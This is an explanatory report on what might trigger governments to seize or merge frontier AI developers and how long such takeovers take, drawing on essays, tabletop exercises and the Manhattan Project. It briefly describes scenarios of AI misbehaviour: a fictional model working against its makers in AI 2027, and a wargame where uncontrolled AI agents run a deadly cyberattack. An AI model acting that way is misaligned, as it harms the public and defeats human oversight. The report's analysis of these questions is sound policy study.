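# What could make governments take over or merge frontier AI developers, and how fast they could do it

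## What state consolidation of AI means and how its speed can be measured

State consolidation of AI is government action that leaves fewer independent developers of the most capable AI systems. A government can do this by seizing a company, forcing or sponsoring a merger, or founding one state-led project that absorbs the private ones. No government had done so by December 2026. For years the idea circulated mostly among AI safety researchers and scenario writers, but it has since reached the White House. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Donald Trump said in June that the federal government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The same week Alex Karp, who runs the defence software firm Palantir, said he had spent six months telling technology executives that "we're going to be nationalized".

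A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability in the world. The five American frontier developers in late 2026 are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse Spark) and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI (Grok). The main Chinese developers are Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen) and DeepSeek. Fortune (2026) also lists Tencent, Xiaomi and MiniMax among the Chinese companies whose models programmers use heavily. On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests and ranks AI models, placed Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, followed by Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Z.ai and Google. By the end of that month it had Google back in the top three.

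The Chinese companies are close behind. In April the US government's AI testing centre judged DeepSeek's newest model to be about eight months behind the best American systems, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The gap appeared to have shrunk much further in July with Moonshot's Kimi K3, and DW now puts it at a few months.

Any such list goes out of date quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model above 50 points on the firm's index in early June 2026, but that six developers did by mid-July. If the US government had merged Anthropic and OpenAI in early June, the merged company would have had four rivals at that level six weeks later, two of them in China and beyond the US government's reach.

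People who study AI risk care about the number of developers for several reasons, some favouring a single developer and others favouring several. More developers means more chances that one of them makes a disastrous mistake. If each of five companies had an independent 2% chance of making one in a given year, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%. A single project as careful as each of those companies would bring the risk back to 2%, but it would have no independent rival to expose its mistakes. Developers also race each other, and a company that fears being overtaken has a reason to cut its testing short. A merger would end the domestic race but might intensify the international one. A single project also concentrates power, because whoever directs it controls everything it can do. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a US national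 project with lightly regulated private development. It rates the risk of misuse as low under the project and high under private development, and the risks of war and of a lasting bad political order as high under the project and medium under private development. It rates the risk of humans losing control of AI as high under both. These ratings are the judgements of two researchers who would prefer a worldwide halt.

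### The ladder of control

Governments have many ways to control a company short of taking it over. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a four-stage escalation of government control in the United States.

The lowest level is visibility, where the government learns what a company is training, how many chips it is using, and the results of its safety tests. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of powerful models to report test results and large computing clusters. It relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president prioritise contracts, allocate materials and support industry for national defence.

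The next level is permission, where officials have a say in whether, when and to whom a model is released. Washington's temporary restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026 is an example. The level above that is integration with defence work, which includes classified versions of models, companies' dependence on military contracts, and a government claim on chips and electricity ahead of other customers. The highest level includes ownership, merger and the single state-led project. A government need not move through these levels in order, and it might skip one or two in a war.

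Soft nationalization means that the state gains growing control over privately owned developers through access rules, contracts, reviews and orders. Hard nationalization means that the state owns a developer or directs its management. Many writers expect the soft kind in the United States, mainly because it gives officials most of the control they want with less legal and political difficulty. China already uses many of the softer forms of control. Companies there register their models with the authorities and work under state planning, and officials can steer them through computing allocation and partnerships with state-owned firms. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and expects Beijing to tighten it well before seizing any company.

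These lower-rung controls do not change the number of developers. Suppose all five American companies had to hand each new model to federal testers 30 days before release. The testers would know far more, and with the right powers they could hold a model back. But there would still be five companies, each running its own training programme, deciding what to build next and worrying about the other four. Heavy rules might eventually push out a weak company, but that would be a side effect and would probably happen slowly.

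Minority shareholdings don't change the number either, though news reports often call them nationalization. The clearest case is the chipmaker Intel, which kept making its own decisions after the US government became a large shareholder. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9% stake for $8.9 billion. According to Intel's announcement, the government got no board seat and no governance or information rights, and it promised to vote with the board on most matters.

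OpenAI's mid-2026 proposal would similarly leave the number of developers unchanged. According to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026), each leading American developer would put 5% of its shares into one public fund, with OpenAI's portion worth about $42.6 billion. Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign of joining. If all the leading developers joined, the public would own 5% of each of five separate companies.

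The size of a government's stake matters less than the rights attached to its shares. A "golden share" can be tiny and still carry a veto over particular decisions, such as closing a factory (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A veto over model releases would put the government on the permission rung even if it owned very little of the company. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 would go much further, taking 50% of the largest AI companies' stock for a public fund with voting rights and board seats. With half the votes, the fund might well be able to direct management, which would be hard nationalization. It could also tell the companies to pool their chips and researchers, which would reduce the number of separate frontier developers.

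A developer is independent, in the sense that matters for consolidation, as long as neither the state nor another developer decides what it trains. A merger of two private companies at the government's urging is therefore consolidation without nationalization. A state laboratory that opens alongside the private ones adds a developer, and leads to consolidation only if it absorbs some of them. If the state seized two companies but let both keep training their own models, there would be two fewer independent developers but the same number of separate systems that could fail.

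### What sets a government moving

A trigger is an event that moves a government from watching AI developers to taking control of them. Two kinds of event come up most often as possible triggers.

A capability jump is a visible, sudden rise in what AI can do, at home or in a rival country. Kimi K3 was one for Washington because it entered Artificial Analysis's index in third place, when many American officials had believed China was six to twelve months behind. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI incident that falls short of catastrophe but shows that one is possible. For example, an AI system that broke into a regional power grid and cut the electricity for an afternoon would be a warning shot, whereas a month-long blackout across a continent would be a catastrophe.

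An event is a trigger only if it causes a government to take control, so it is often impossible to identify one on the day it happens. Most alarming events lead to hearings, statements and perhaps a new reporting rule, which are at the low end of the scale of state control. Growing military dependence on a model can also lead a government to take control without any single dramatic event. In that case, anyone measuring the speed of consolidation has to choose the starting date largely by judgment.

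### What "in time" means

Consolidation usually counts as timely if it happens before AI reaches transformative capability, meaning the ability to change the economy or the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution. Barnett and Scher use the same comparison for AI that exceeds human performance at most cognitive tasks. The definition is based on what AI can do. The effects of that capability may follow much later, as factories reorganise and armies retrain, so a government that waited for the change to appear in economic statistics would miss the deadline.

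AI could become "able to change the balance of power" years before or after it becomes "able to change the economy", and AI in December 2026 is already strong enough for this gap to matter. Artificial Analysis dropped a well-known test of scientific reasoning from its index in September because models had saturated it, and it now tests them on office projects that would take weeks and involve thousands of files. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected organisations because it is good at finding security flaws, and The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, was using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Someone concerned mainly with cyber power could argue that AI is already able to change the balance of power.

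It looks different on an economic test, because an industrial revolution would have to show up across whole sectors. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached nearly $47 billion by May 2026, 47 times the figure of early 2025. That is very fast growth for a company, but the revenue still equals well under 1% of American output.

Other tests fall in between, such as when AI can do AI research without people. The Cairo Review essay, written around June 2026, suggested that this might be less than a year away. It also warned that there would be no clear-cut moment like the Trinity test, the first explosion of an atomic bomb. Two forecasters can therefore agree about everything AI will do in 2028 and still disagree about whether a government takeover that year would be early or late. A forecast of "transformative AI" is of little use for judging this until the forecaster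 states the test.

### Three lags

Speed is easier to measure in three parts. The decision lag is the time from the trigger to the government's decision to act. The takeover lag runs from that decision to working control, when the government can direct the staff, the chips and the training runs. A signed order or a nominal change of ownership is not enough. The output lag runs from working control to the result the government wanted.

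In a hypothetical case, a Chinese developer releases a model far ahead of every American one, and the US government responds by merging the American companies' frontier teams into a single project to retake the lead.

| Date | Event | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The Chinese model appears | |
| 15 June 2027 | The president orders the merger | Decision lag: 3½ months |
| 15 January 2028 | After lawsuits, resignations and security checks, the project's director controls the combined staff and chips | Takeover lag: 7 months |
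| 15 January 2029 | The project finishes a model that beats the Chinese one | Output lag: 12 months |

The whole effort takes 22½ months. Call the lags D, T and O, and let X be the time from the trigger to transformative capability. The government has control in time if D + T is less than X, and it has its result in time if D + T + O is less than X. Suppose AI somewhere in the world passes the chosen test on 1 July 2028, so X is 16 months. The government then gains control 5½ months before that date and gets its result 6½ months after it.

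Whether that counts as success depends on why the government acted. If it only wanted to stop a dangerous training run, the output lag would be close to zero, since it could stop the run on the day it gained control. If it wanted to be ahead of China, it failed, because all three lags had to fit in the time available and they didn't.

X can also change. A takeover that drives away researchers may delay transformative capability at home without delaying it abroad. Preparation affects the other side of the inequality. A government that already has a plan and has settled the legal questions could cut both the decision lag and the takeover lag, perhaps by a lot.

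The lags begin with a trigger, and nobody knows when one will come, so that part of the question needs probabilities. A base rate is how often something happened in comparable past cases. For example, if governments took over the leading firms in 3 of 20 similar emergencies, the base rate is 15%. A hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is 5% and transformative capability is four years away, the chance of a trigger before then is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

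The chance of finishing in time is lower, because the trigger can come too late. With the lags in the table, the government can gain control within the four years only if the trigger comes at least 10½ months before they end, which lowers the chance to about 15%. It can get its result in time only if the trigger comes at least 22½ months before the end, and the chance of that is about 10%. Assuming a constant hazard rate probably makes these chances too high. If alarming events become more common as AI gets stronger, more of the triggers will come in the last months, when the least time remains.

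## Arguments and scenarios about what would make a government act

No government has yet taken over a frontier AI developer, so the evidence about what would make one do so is mostly arguments, plus some exercises in which officials act out an invented crisis. Most of the people making these arguments expect the state to step in, but they disagree about whether it will need to own or merge developers.

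### A government project by 2028

The best-known prediction is Leopold Aschenbrenner's. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. He expected superintelligence, AI much smarter than any person, by 2030. His argument runs roughly like this:

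1. Superintelligence will decide the military balance between states.
2. The evidence for this will pile up until scientists, executives and officials agree on it, before superintelligence arrives.
3. The United States does not leave weapons of that importance under private command.
4. Private companies can't keep such a system safe from Chinese spies, and competition will push them to rush.
5. So the government will take charge, and the leading companies will "voluntarily" merge into a national effort.

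For the timing, he drew on early 2020, when American officials dismissed covid for weeks before the country shut down and Congress committed more than 10% of GDP. He expected Washington to act late and clumsily again, as it did with the atomic bomb, when more than two years passed between Einstein's 1939 letter to the president and the full-scale effort. The covid comparison supports his view of speed but not of mergers, because Congress spent trillions and left the vaccine makers under their existing owners.

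The argument has a similar gap. A government can command a weapon without owning or merging the companies that develop it, as Aschenbrenner's own examples show. Boeing built the B-29 bomber as a private company, and he thinks the AI companies might end up with the same relationship to the Pentagon that Boeing and Lockheed Martin have now. His case for a merger rests mostly on the danger of racing. He thinks the companies would have to coordinate to give up some of their lead for the sake of safety, and that the country would want its best scientists and all its chips in one effort. If officials worry mainly about spies, they could add guards and security vetting at five companies without merging them.

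Aschenbrenner thought spying was fairly likely to be a big part of the trigger. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his warning that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, so by June 2026 at the latest. *America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 study of how to set up and secure such a project, says all the American frontier developers are "almost certainly" penetrated already. Outsiders can't easily check either claim, and China's progress since then doesn't settle the matter, because it may have come from Chinese developers' own research.

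The early steps of Aschenbrenner's prediction have happened roughly on schedule. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that OpenAI's o3 model was beating PhD-level experts on advanced science questions by 2025. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos because of the model's hacking ability is close to the frightening demonstration Aschenbrenner had in mind. He expected the US government to start considering whether it needed a Manhattan Project for AGI around 2026 or 2027, but it did so sooner. Gibbons (2026) reports in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that a congressional commission recommended one in its 2024 report, and that the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

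The companies have not merged, their researchers have not moved to a secure site, and Congress has not voted trillions for chips and power, so consolidation hasn't happened. The nearest thing to a voluntary national effort is the executive order of June 2026, which lets developers choose to give the government 30 days' early access to a model. Aschenbrenner's prediction runs to the end of 2028, so it could still come true. But he wrote that the project would come "in some form", and extensive defence contracts might meet that description without changing the number of developers.

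### A sprint down the runway

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) proposed a more exact trigger, the moment when a government comes to believe that it needs only money and engineering to build AGI.

Levin and Maas start from the idea that a research problem has a "surface area", meaning how far it can be divided into parts that many people can work on at once. In 1932, no amount of money would have bought the United States an atomic bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend it on. Ten years later, physicists had a list of separate problems, such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives, and money could speed up work on all of them. Levin and Maas call the period after such a list exists the "runway", and a huge state effort during it a "sprint". The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4% of American GDP at their peak, which would have been around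 $80 billion a year in 2020. A sprint of that size might shorten a path of ten years or more to between three and a half and eight years.

Before the runway, states can risk cooperating, because breaking an agreement would gain them only modest advantages, such as better hacking tools. Once they think they are on the runway, their incentives change suddenly, because each government wants to be first and reasons that if it can race ahead, the other can too.

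A government doesn't have to be confident to reason this way. Suppose it rates the harm from sprinting at 1 and the harm from a rival reaching AGI alone at 20. If sprinting is sure to prevent that outcome, the government should sprint whenever it thinks the chance of it happening otherwise is above 1 in 20. The rival can make the same calculation, and any sign that the other side is sprinting raises its estimate.

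Whether governments act therefore depends on what they believe, and they may be mistaken. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on a programme that Levin and Maas regard as a premature attempt at something like AGI. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that most of the danger comes from the long period of ambiguity before AGI, when miscalculation is easiest. If she is right, a false alarm could set off a sprint as easily as a real breakthrough.

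Levin and Maas thought in 2020 that the field had probably not reached the runway. One of their main reasons was that no AI lab had secured even a few billion dollars a year, which investors would surely have supplied if anyone had a convincing plan. Anthropic's revenue alone is now many times that amount, and American technology companies together spend far more than $80 billion a year on AI. By this measure, the field has reached the runway, but neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly started a sprint.

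Perhaps officials still don't believe it. Private money may also have replaced the state's. Levin and Maas defined a sprint as something the private sector couldn't afford, but companies can now afford one at $80 billion a year. A government joining now would have to contribute things companies can't easily buy, such as fast permits, secrecy, or an order to pool their chips, and only the pooling would reduce the number of developers. Levin and Maas also allowed for a sprint that consists of secret support for private companies. Their argument is a good reason to expect state money if the two governments come to fear each other's progress, but a weaker reason to expect a merger.

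### Control without a takeover

Supporters of the soft nationalization thesis start from premises that Aschenbrenner would mostly accept: private American companies lead in AI, their systems will matter for national security, and the US government will not willingly lose its military and technological lead. They conclude that officials will choose whatever mix of measures short of a takeover addresses their current concerns, and will add more as those concerns grow. These measures include oversight of daily operations, limits on large training runs, vetting of staff and customers, and security rules. Officials would seize a company only if all of these failed.

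Supporters of the thesis doubt an outright takeover mainly because of the companies' size. Google and Meta are each worth more than $1 trillion, and their frontier AI teams are closely integrated with the rest of the business. Taking either the company or the team would hurt shareholders, disrupt markets and go against four decades of American privatisation. When supporters do imagine an outright takeover, the target is a company far smaller than Google, a biotech firm whose model has made terrible bioweapons easy to design.

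Critics object that this treats AI as a normal industry. They argue that if officials came to believe superintelligence would decide the country's future, they would accept the cost of compensating some shareholders and find a legal way to take over. The usual reply is that a government can have control without ownership, and one that already controls a model's military and intelligence uses gains little by also owning a chatbot business.

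The reply is convincing about ownership, but it doesn't rule out consolidation, because a government could use the softer levers to reduce the number of developers. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the president might be able to use the Defense Production Act to steer computing resources to a government project, leaving nobody else with enough chips for a frontier training run. Whether the law allows this is disputed. If it happened, the other companies would keep their shareholders and older models but would no longer be frontier developers.

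Timing is the other weak point. Some supporters of the thesis think officials may need three to five years to become as alarmed as AI safety researchers already are, and that governments will gradually start using the levers over those years. If transformative capability is only two years away, that is too slow, and governments would have to choose between a rushed takeover and none. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* suggests that control could begin much faster and less formally. A couple of officials could visit each developer, politely ask to follow its progress, and mention the export laws that might apply if it refused. This would need no vote in Congress, and the officials could ask for more as AGI got closer. But it leaves open whether governments would take control early enough to stop AGI spreading to many developers.

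### Triggers for Washington and Beijing

The Cairo Review essay lists four developments that could push Washington to take more control of frontier AI developers. The examples in this table come from the essay. The last column gives the mildest remedy that seems to address each problem.

| Trigger | Example | Mildest remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | A model finds unknown software flaws or makes biological engineering much easier, and its developer admits that general release is unsafe | A government veto over release |
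| Loss of visibility | Officials learn of a major training run too late, or can't evaluate it themselves | Compulsory reporting and inspection |
| Military dependence | Models become central to cyber operations, targeting or logistics | Guaranteed access and the right to override the company |
| Geopolitical shock | A Chinese breakthrough, or evidence that a rival has paired frontier models with its military | Faster progress at home |

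Only a geopolitical shock gives officials an obvious reason to want fewer developers. If they think the country is behind, pooling chips and researchers may look like the quickest way to catch up. After discovering a dangerous model or a hidden training run, they would need inspectors with real powers. Military dependence might even count against a merger, since an army that relies on one supplier has good reason to want a second. The triggers could also occur together. If an American and a Chinese developer crossed the same threshold in the same month, Washington would have reason both to restrict its companies and to speed them up. Putting them all in one project is one of the few ways to attempt both.

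For Beijing the essay gives five conditions:

- One company or model becomes indispensable while resisting official guidance.
- A model causes a serious safety incident or political disturbance.
- War or an acute crisis breaks out, over Taiwan for example, or sanctions threaten China's supply of chips.
- The United States crosses a dangerous capability threshold while China still depends on private firms whose interests differ from the state's.
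- The state loses control of computing power, for instance because companies train their models on clusters abroad.

Two of these, Beijing's worries about political disturbance and about companies escaping its control altogether, have no close counterpart on the American list.

Even then, the essay predicts that Beijing would first tighten the controls it already has, for example by placing more party officials inside the company. A state gains less from seizing a company it can already steer. A takeover is also riskier than it might seem, because the best Chinese developers depend on engineers who could go elsewhere and on the freedom to try things quickly. If a takeover drove those engineers out, the company would fall behind, and officials could not order it back to the frontier.

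The United States may nationalize its AI companies before China does, contrary to the usual assumption that China would act first because it can. The US government has weaker tools for managing the companies day to day, and the essay warns that it could leave them alone until a crisis and then improvise. An outright seizure would be legally much harder in the United States, but US officials might have fewer other options ready when the crisis came.

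### A developer that runs out of money

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) starts from the possibility that the two companies are financially weak, whereas all the triggers above involve AI companies that are strong and frightening. Frontier models cost a great deal to train and lose their value within months. Rivals' models behave much the same, which pushes prices down, and Chinese developers a few months behind give theirs away. If investors decided that OpenAI and Anthropic would never earn a lasting profit, the companies could collapse while millions of people still relied on their products.

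In that case Schneier and Sanders want the government to turn both into public agencies. Research and product development would work like the existing national laboratories, and the data centres something like a public water or electricity utility. They are arguing for what the government should do, and a collapse could easily end another way. Google or Microsoft might buy the remains, which would reduce the number of developers but would count as state consolidation only if officials had pushed for the sale. The government might also lend the companies money and leave them as they were.

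Still, a financial collapse would remove some of the obstacles that slow a takeover. The price would be low and owners facing bankruptcy have less reason to fight in court, so the takeover lag could be short. The output lag might be long, because Schneier and Sanders would cut researchers' pay to civil service levels and accept that some would leave. A collapse would probably not give the government the whole industry, because Google and Meta have large businesses outside AI and could survive a crash that ruined their smaller rivals.

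A government that tried to pay nothing might spend longer in court. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, argues from the left for using the Defense Production Act to seize the AI companies without compensation, and he had to explain that he was not proposing a bailout. France, by contrast, paid large sums to the owners of the industries it nationalized in the 1980s.

### Reasons to hold back

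Adam Thierer gave the fullest case against state control in June 2026, in an article for the free-market think tank R Street. He argues that competition reveals which ideas work, and that when officials own part of an industry, they start choosing winners and companies put their effort into pleasing them. His example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American air fares and routes. It protected the existing airlines so much that the economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter had brought in to fix it, decided to abolish it. Thierer also notes that the Trump administration has already used its special rights in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. He thinks that the United States would lose its lead over China under state control, and that a government with power over AI companies would use it to influence what their models tell people.

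David Sacks, formerly Trump's "AI czar", worries most about political control. *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) reports his warning that a central government AI could rewrite history, watch citizens and make public benefits depend on approved behaviour. He thinks the United States would not really have won the AI race if it beat China but ended up with a Chinese-style system of social control.

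Aschenbrenner answers the worry about power by asking who else would hold it. He argues that courts, elections and military law have long restrained governments, while AI companies' special governance arrangements "collapsed the first time they were tested". His answer to the worry about competitiveness is that innovation helps little if China steals the results. A commenter on *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* notes that American export controls already aim to keep advanced chips from China. Anyone who stole a finished model's weights, the numbers that make it up, could skip the expensive training that those chips are for.

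Thierer and Sacks mainly argue that a takeover would be bad. Their arguments affect the chance of one only if the people in power agree, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Sacks published his warning on a Friday in June, and later that day Trump spoke warmly of a "partnership" that might give the public a share in the companies. Beijing does seem to take Thierer's point about innovation seriously, at least in The Cairo Review's account. Arguments for restraint probably influence officials most when there is no crisis. After a Chinese breakthrough or a deadly cyberattack, officials might care less that state-run firms tend to be slow.

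### Scenarios and exercises

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and their co-authors, is the most detailed published story about how a government takeover might happen. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that automates most of its research during 2027. China acts first, gradually drawing its best researchers into a single collective from mid-2026. When Chinese spies steal an OpenBrain model in early 2027, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. In October a leak reveals that the newest model may be working against its makers, and officials join a committee that oversees the company. In one of the two endings, the president then uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and move most of their chips to it, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power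 from 20% to 50%.

In this story the government takes about eight months to go from the theft to joint oversight, and it consolidates the industry only after OpenBrain has built a superhuman AI researcher, which is too late by most tests. One step has already not happened on schedule, since the main Chinese developers were still separate companies in late 2026. Each uncertain step also makes the whole story less likely. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A story like this is more useful for showing how one step could lead to another than for estimating how likely the ending is.

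Tabletop exercises have the advantage that real people make the choices. RAND, an American research institute, runs a series called "Day After AGI", in which players usually act as the president's senior national security advisers. Each exercise takes two hours and requires no preparation from the players. They discuss what to recommend in a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, then discuss it again after the crisis has changed, usually for the worse. In an early account of the programme, Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs across nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now counts hundreds of runs.

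Two Moonshots is the scenario closest to a consolidation trigger. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of it. Players first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has passed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support. This situation is very close to Levin and Maas's "runway".

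Players spent much of their time on whether the technical claims were true. They often recommended investment and looser energy rules, and looked for ways to give the companies sensitive or classified data. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted to move faster than normal government procedure allows. Players who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some of the lead for an understanding with China. The main findings include a call for a framework that lets the government and the companies work together, but no call for a forced merger. So even a state-funded Chinese sprint, which should be about the strongest trigger for a takeover or merger, mostly led these players to ask how to help the American companies.

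The Robot Insurgency scenario tests how a government might respond to a warning shot. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in another *Infinite Potential* report, ran it four times, starting in spring 2025. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, and power and water systems, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. A week later, investigators establish that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

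The four groups had 50 players in total, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts. One group had a single official among twelve players, while another consisted entirely of officials. In all four, the players' advice depended on who they thought was responsible. The government would have to prepare for war, perhaps around Taiwan, if China had attacked, but work with China to lock down networks if the cause was a rogue AI, and it could hardly do both. The players wanted faster analysis of AI systems and a list of what to disconnect. Many noted that the people with the skills for this analysis work for AI companies, so the government might need to partner with those companies.

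Other governments have held similar exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, spent a day on AI scenarios with the think tank CIGI in spring 2025. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends that governments start assessing the hardest cases immediately. None of these four countries could seize the American companies whose models might cause a crisis.

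The exercises are good at revealing what officials would want to know, which of their options conflict, and which plans don't exist. They can't measure how long officials would take to decide, because the designers choose how much time passes between turns. Players also don't have to carry out what they recommend, so they never face a company's lawsuit, researchers resigning, or a president who overrules them. Girven describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction, and RAND designed the exercises to find gaps in planning. The absence of a takeover from the findings is therefore only modest evidence that real officials would avoid one.

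The designers also choose the trigger, so repeating the exercise can't show how often such a crisis would happen. Suppose half of all groups recommended a merger after a Chinese breakthrough. If the chance of such a breakthrough before transformative capability were 10%, and real officials behaved like the players, the chance of a merger by that route would be 5%. The exercises can help estimate the 50%, but other evidence is needed to estimate the 10%.

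## How fast governments built emergency programmes

Real emergencies are a better guide than hypothetical ones to how long a government takes to act. Four US cases are well documented: the atomic bomb, the conversion of the car industry to war work, the response to Sputnik, and the covid vaccines.

| Programme | Trigger | Decision lag | Takeover lag | Output lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Einstein's letter reaches Roosevelt, October 1939 | 27 months | 7 months | 35 months, to the first atomic test |
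| Industrial conversion | Pearl Harbor, December 1941 | 6 weeks | 2½ weeks | About 21 months, to peak war production |
| NASA | Sputnik, October 1957 | 6 months | 6 months | Almost 11 years, to the Moon landing |
| Operation Warp Speed | China publishes the virus's genome, January 2020 | 4 months | 1 week | 7 months, to the first vaccinations |

Choosing different dates would change some of these figures a lot. The four cases also make governments look faster than they usually are, because people remember the emergency programmes that worked. *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, by D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, lists seven American innovation programmes that each cost more than $1 billion in 2023 dollars. One of them, the Strategic Defense Initiative, spent $63 billion between 1984 and 1993 on missile defences in space and never deployed any.

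### The atomic bomb

Physicists first approached the US Navy, in the spring of 1939. The Navy expressed interest and asked to be kept informed, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the government's first public account of the project. Einstein signed his letter to Roosevelt about uranium bombs on 2 August, but Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, could not present it until 11 October. Roosevelt was noncommittal that day, but Sachs persuaded him over breakfast the next morning, according to the US Energy Department's official history, *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010). A committee on uranium met on 21 October.

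By that measure the decision lag was one day, although Roosevelt had only decided to find out more. The government first funded uranium research in February 1940, with $6,000. Most of the work in 1939 and 1940 took place in university laboratories, and private foundations paid for most of it.

This caution was reasonable at first. A bomb needed uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, and nobody could separate it in quantity. One separating instrument of the kind available in 1940 would have taken 27,000 years to collect a gram. Even Enrico Fermi, who was leading the experiments on chain reactions, thought in 1939 that a bomb was unlikely.

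Roosevelt could decide quickly when someone he trusted brought him a plan. In June 1940, with France about to fall, the engineer Vannevar Bush got his approval in less than ten minutes for a national committee on defence research, which took over the uranium work. Bush then needed evidence that uranium would matter in the coming war, but the two reviews he commissioned from the National Academy of Sciences, in May and July 1941, provided none.

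The evidence came from a British group, the MAUD Committee, which had been studying the problem since spring 1940 and whose report reached Bush in July 1941. The committee estimated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium-235, named a method for separating it, and said that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, which could be ready in about two years. Bush took these findings to Roosevelt in October. Roosevelt told him to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but to go no further than research. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, and on 19 January 1942 Roosevelt approved the project in a handwritten note.

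The MAUD report moved the government to act, although its forecast was less accurate than that of the May 1941 review. The review had disappointed Bush by saying that there would certainly be no bomb before 1945, which turned out to be right. MAUD's estimate of two years would have meant a bomb in 1943. Officials seem to have needed a definite plan from credible people more than an accurate date.

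If the MAUD report was the trigger, the decision lag was six months rather than 27. This fits Levin and Maas's idea of a runway, because before July 1941 there was no list of engineering problems to fund. But some of the delay was avoidable. The British took a little over a year to work out whether a bomb was feasible, which the Americans had barely looked into, and the physicist Ernest Lawrence was complaining in early 1941 that the uranium committee was too slow. A similar American study in 1940 might have saved a year.

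Gosling writes that "no single decision created the American atomic bomb project", so measuring the takeover lag also requires judgment. The Army set up its Manhattan District on 13 August 1942, 34 months after Sachs's visit. The district's first commander knew no nuclear physics and put off buying a Tennessee site that the scientists wanted immediately. Leslie Groves replaced him as head of the project on 17 September and within two days had moved to acquire the site and obtained a higher priority for materials.

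Groves met little resistance from the scientists' employers, because the government was already paying for the work. Bush's wartime science office had built few laboratories and instead signed contracts with universities and companies. By October 1941 its projects involved 78% of the country's leading physicists, according to *A New Endless Frontier* (2026), an essay from the Washington technology think tank SCSP. Industry was more hesitant. The chemical company DuPont told Groves that mass-producing plutonium by 1945 was possible but unlikely. He appealed to the company's patriotism, and it took the job as a contractor.

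Moving quickly after that was expensive. The Manhattan Project cost about $2.2 billion, or $37 billion in 2023 dollars, and employed more than 130,000 people, according to the National Park Service. In May 1942 Vannevar Bush's advisers couldn't tell which of four methods of making bomb material would work, so they recommended pursuing all four. In November the project dropped one and took the other three from the laboratory to full-size factories without the usual pilot plants.

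Skipping that stage caused repeated problems. Rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted the magnets in the first electromagnetic separation unit, and Groves shut it down in December 1943. Builders had started on a huge gaseous diffusion plant before anyone could make the membrane it depended on. In June 1944 Groves added thermal diffusion, which his advisers had earlier passed over, to supply slightly enriched uranium to the electromagnetic plant. The first bomb test, Trinity, took place on 16 July 1945, after Germany had surrendered. Fear of German progress had been the main reason for hurrying, but Germany was hardly closer to a bomb than when the war began.

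### Turning car factories to war work

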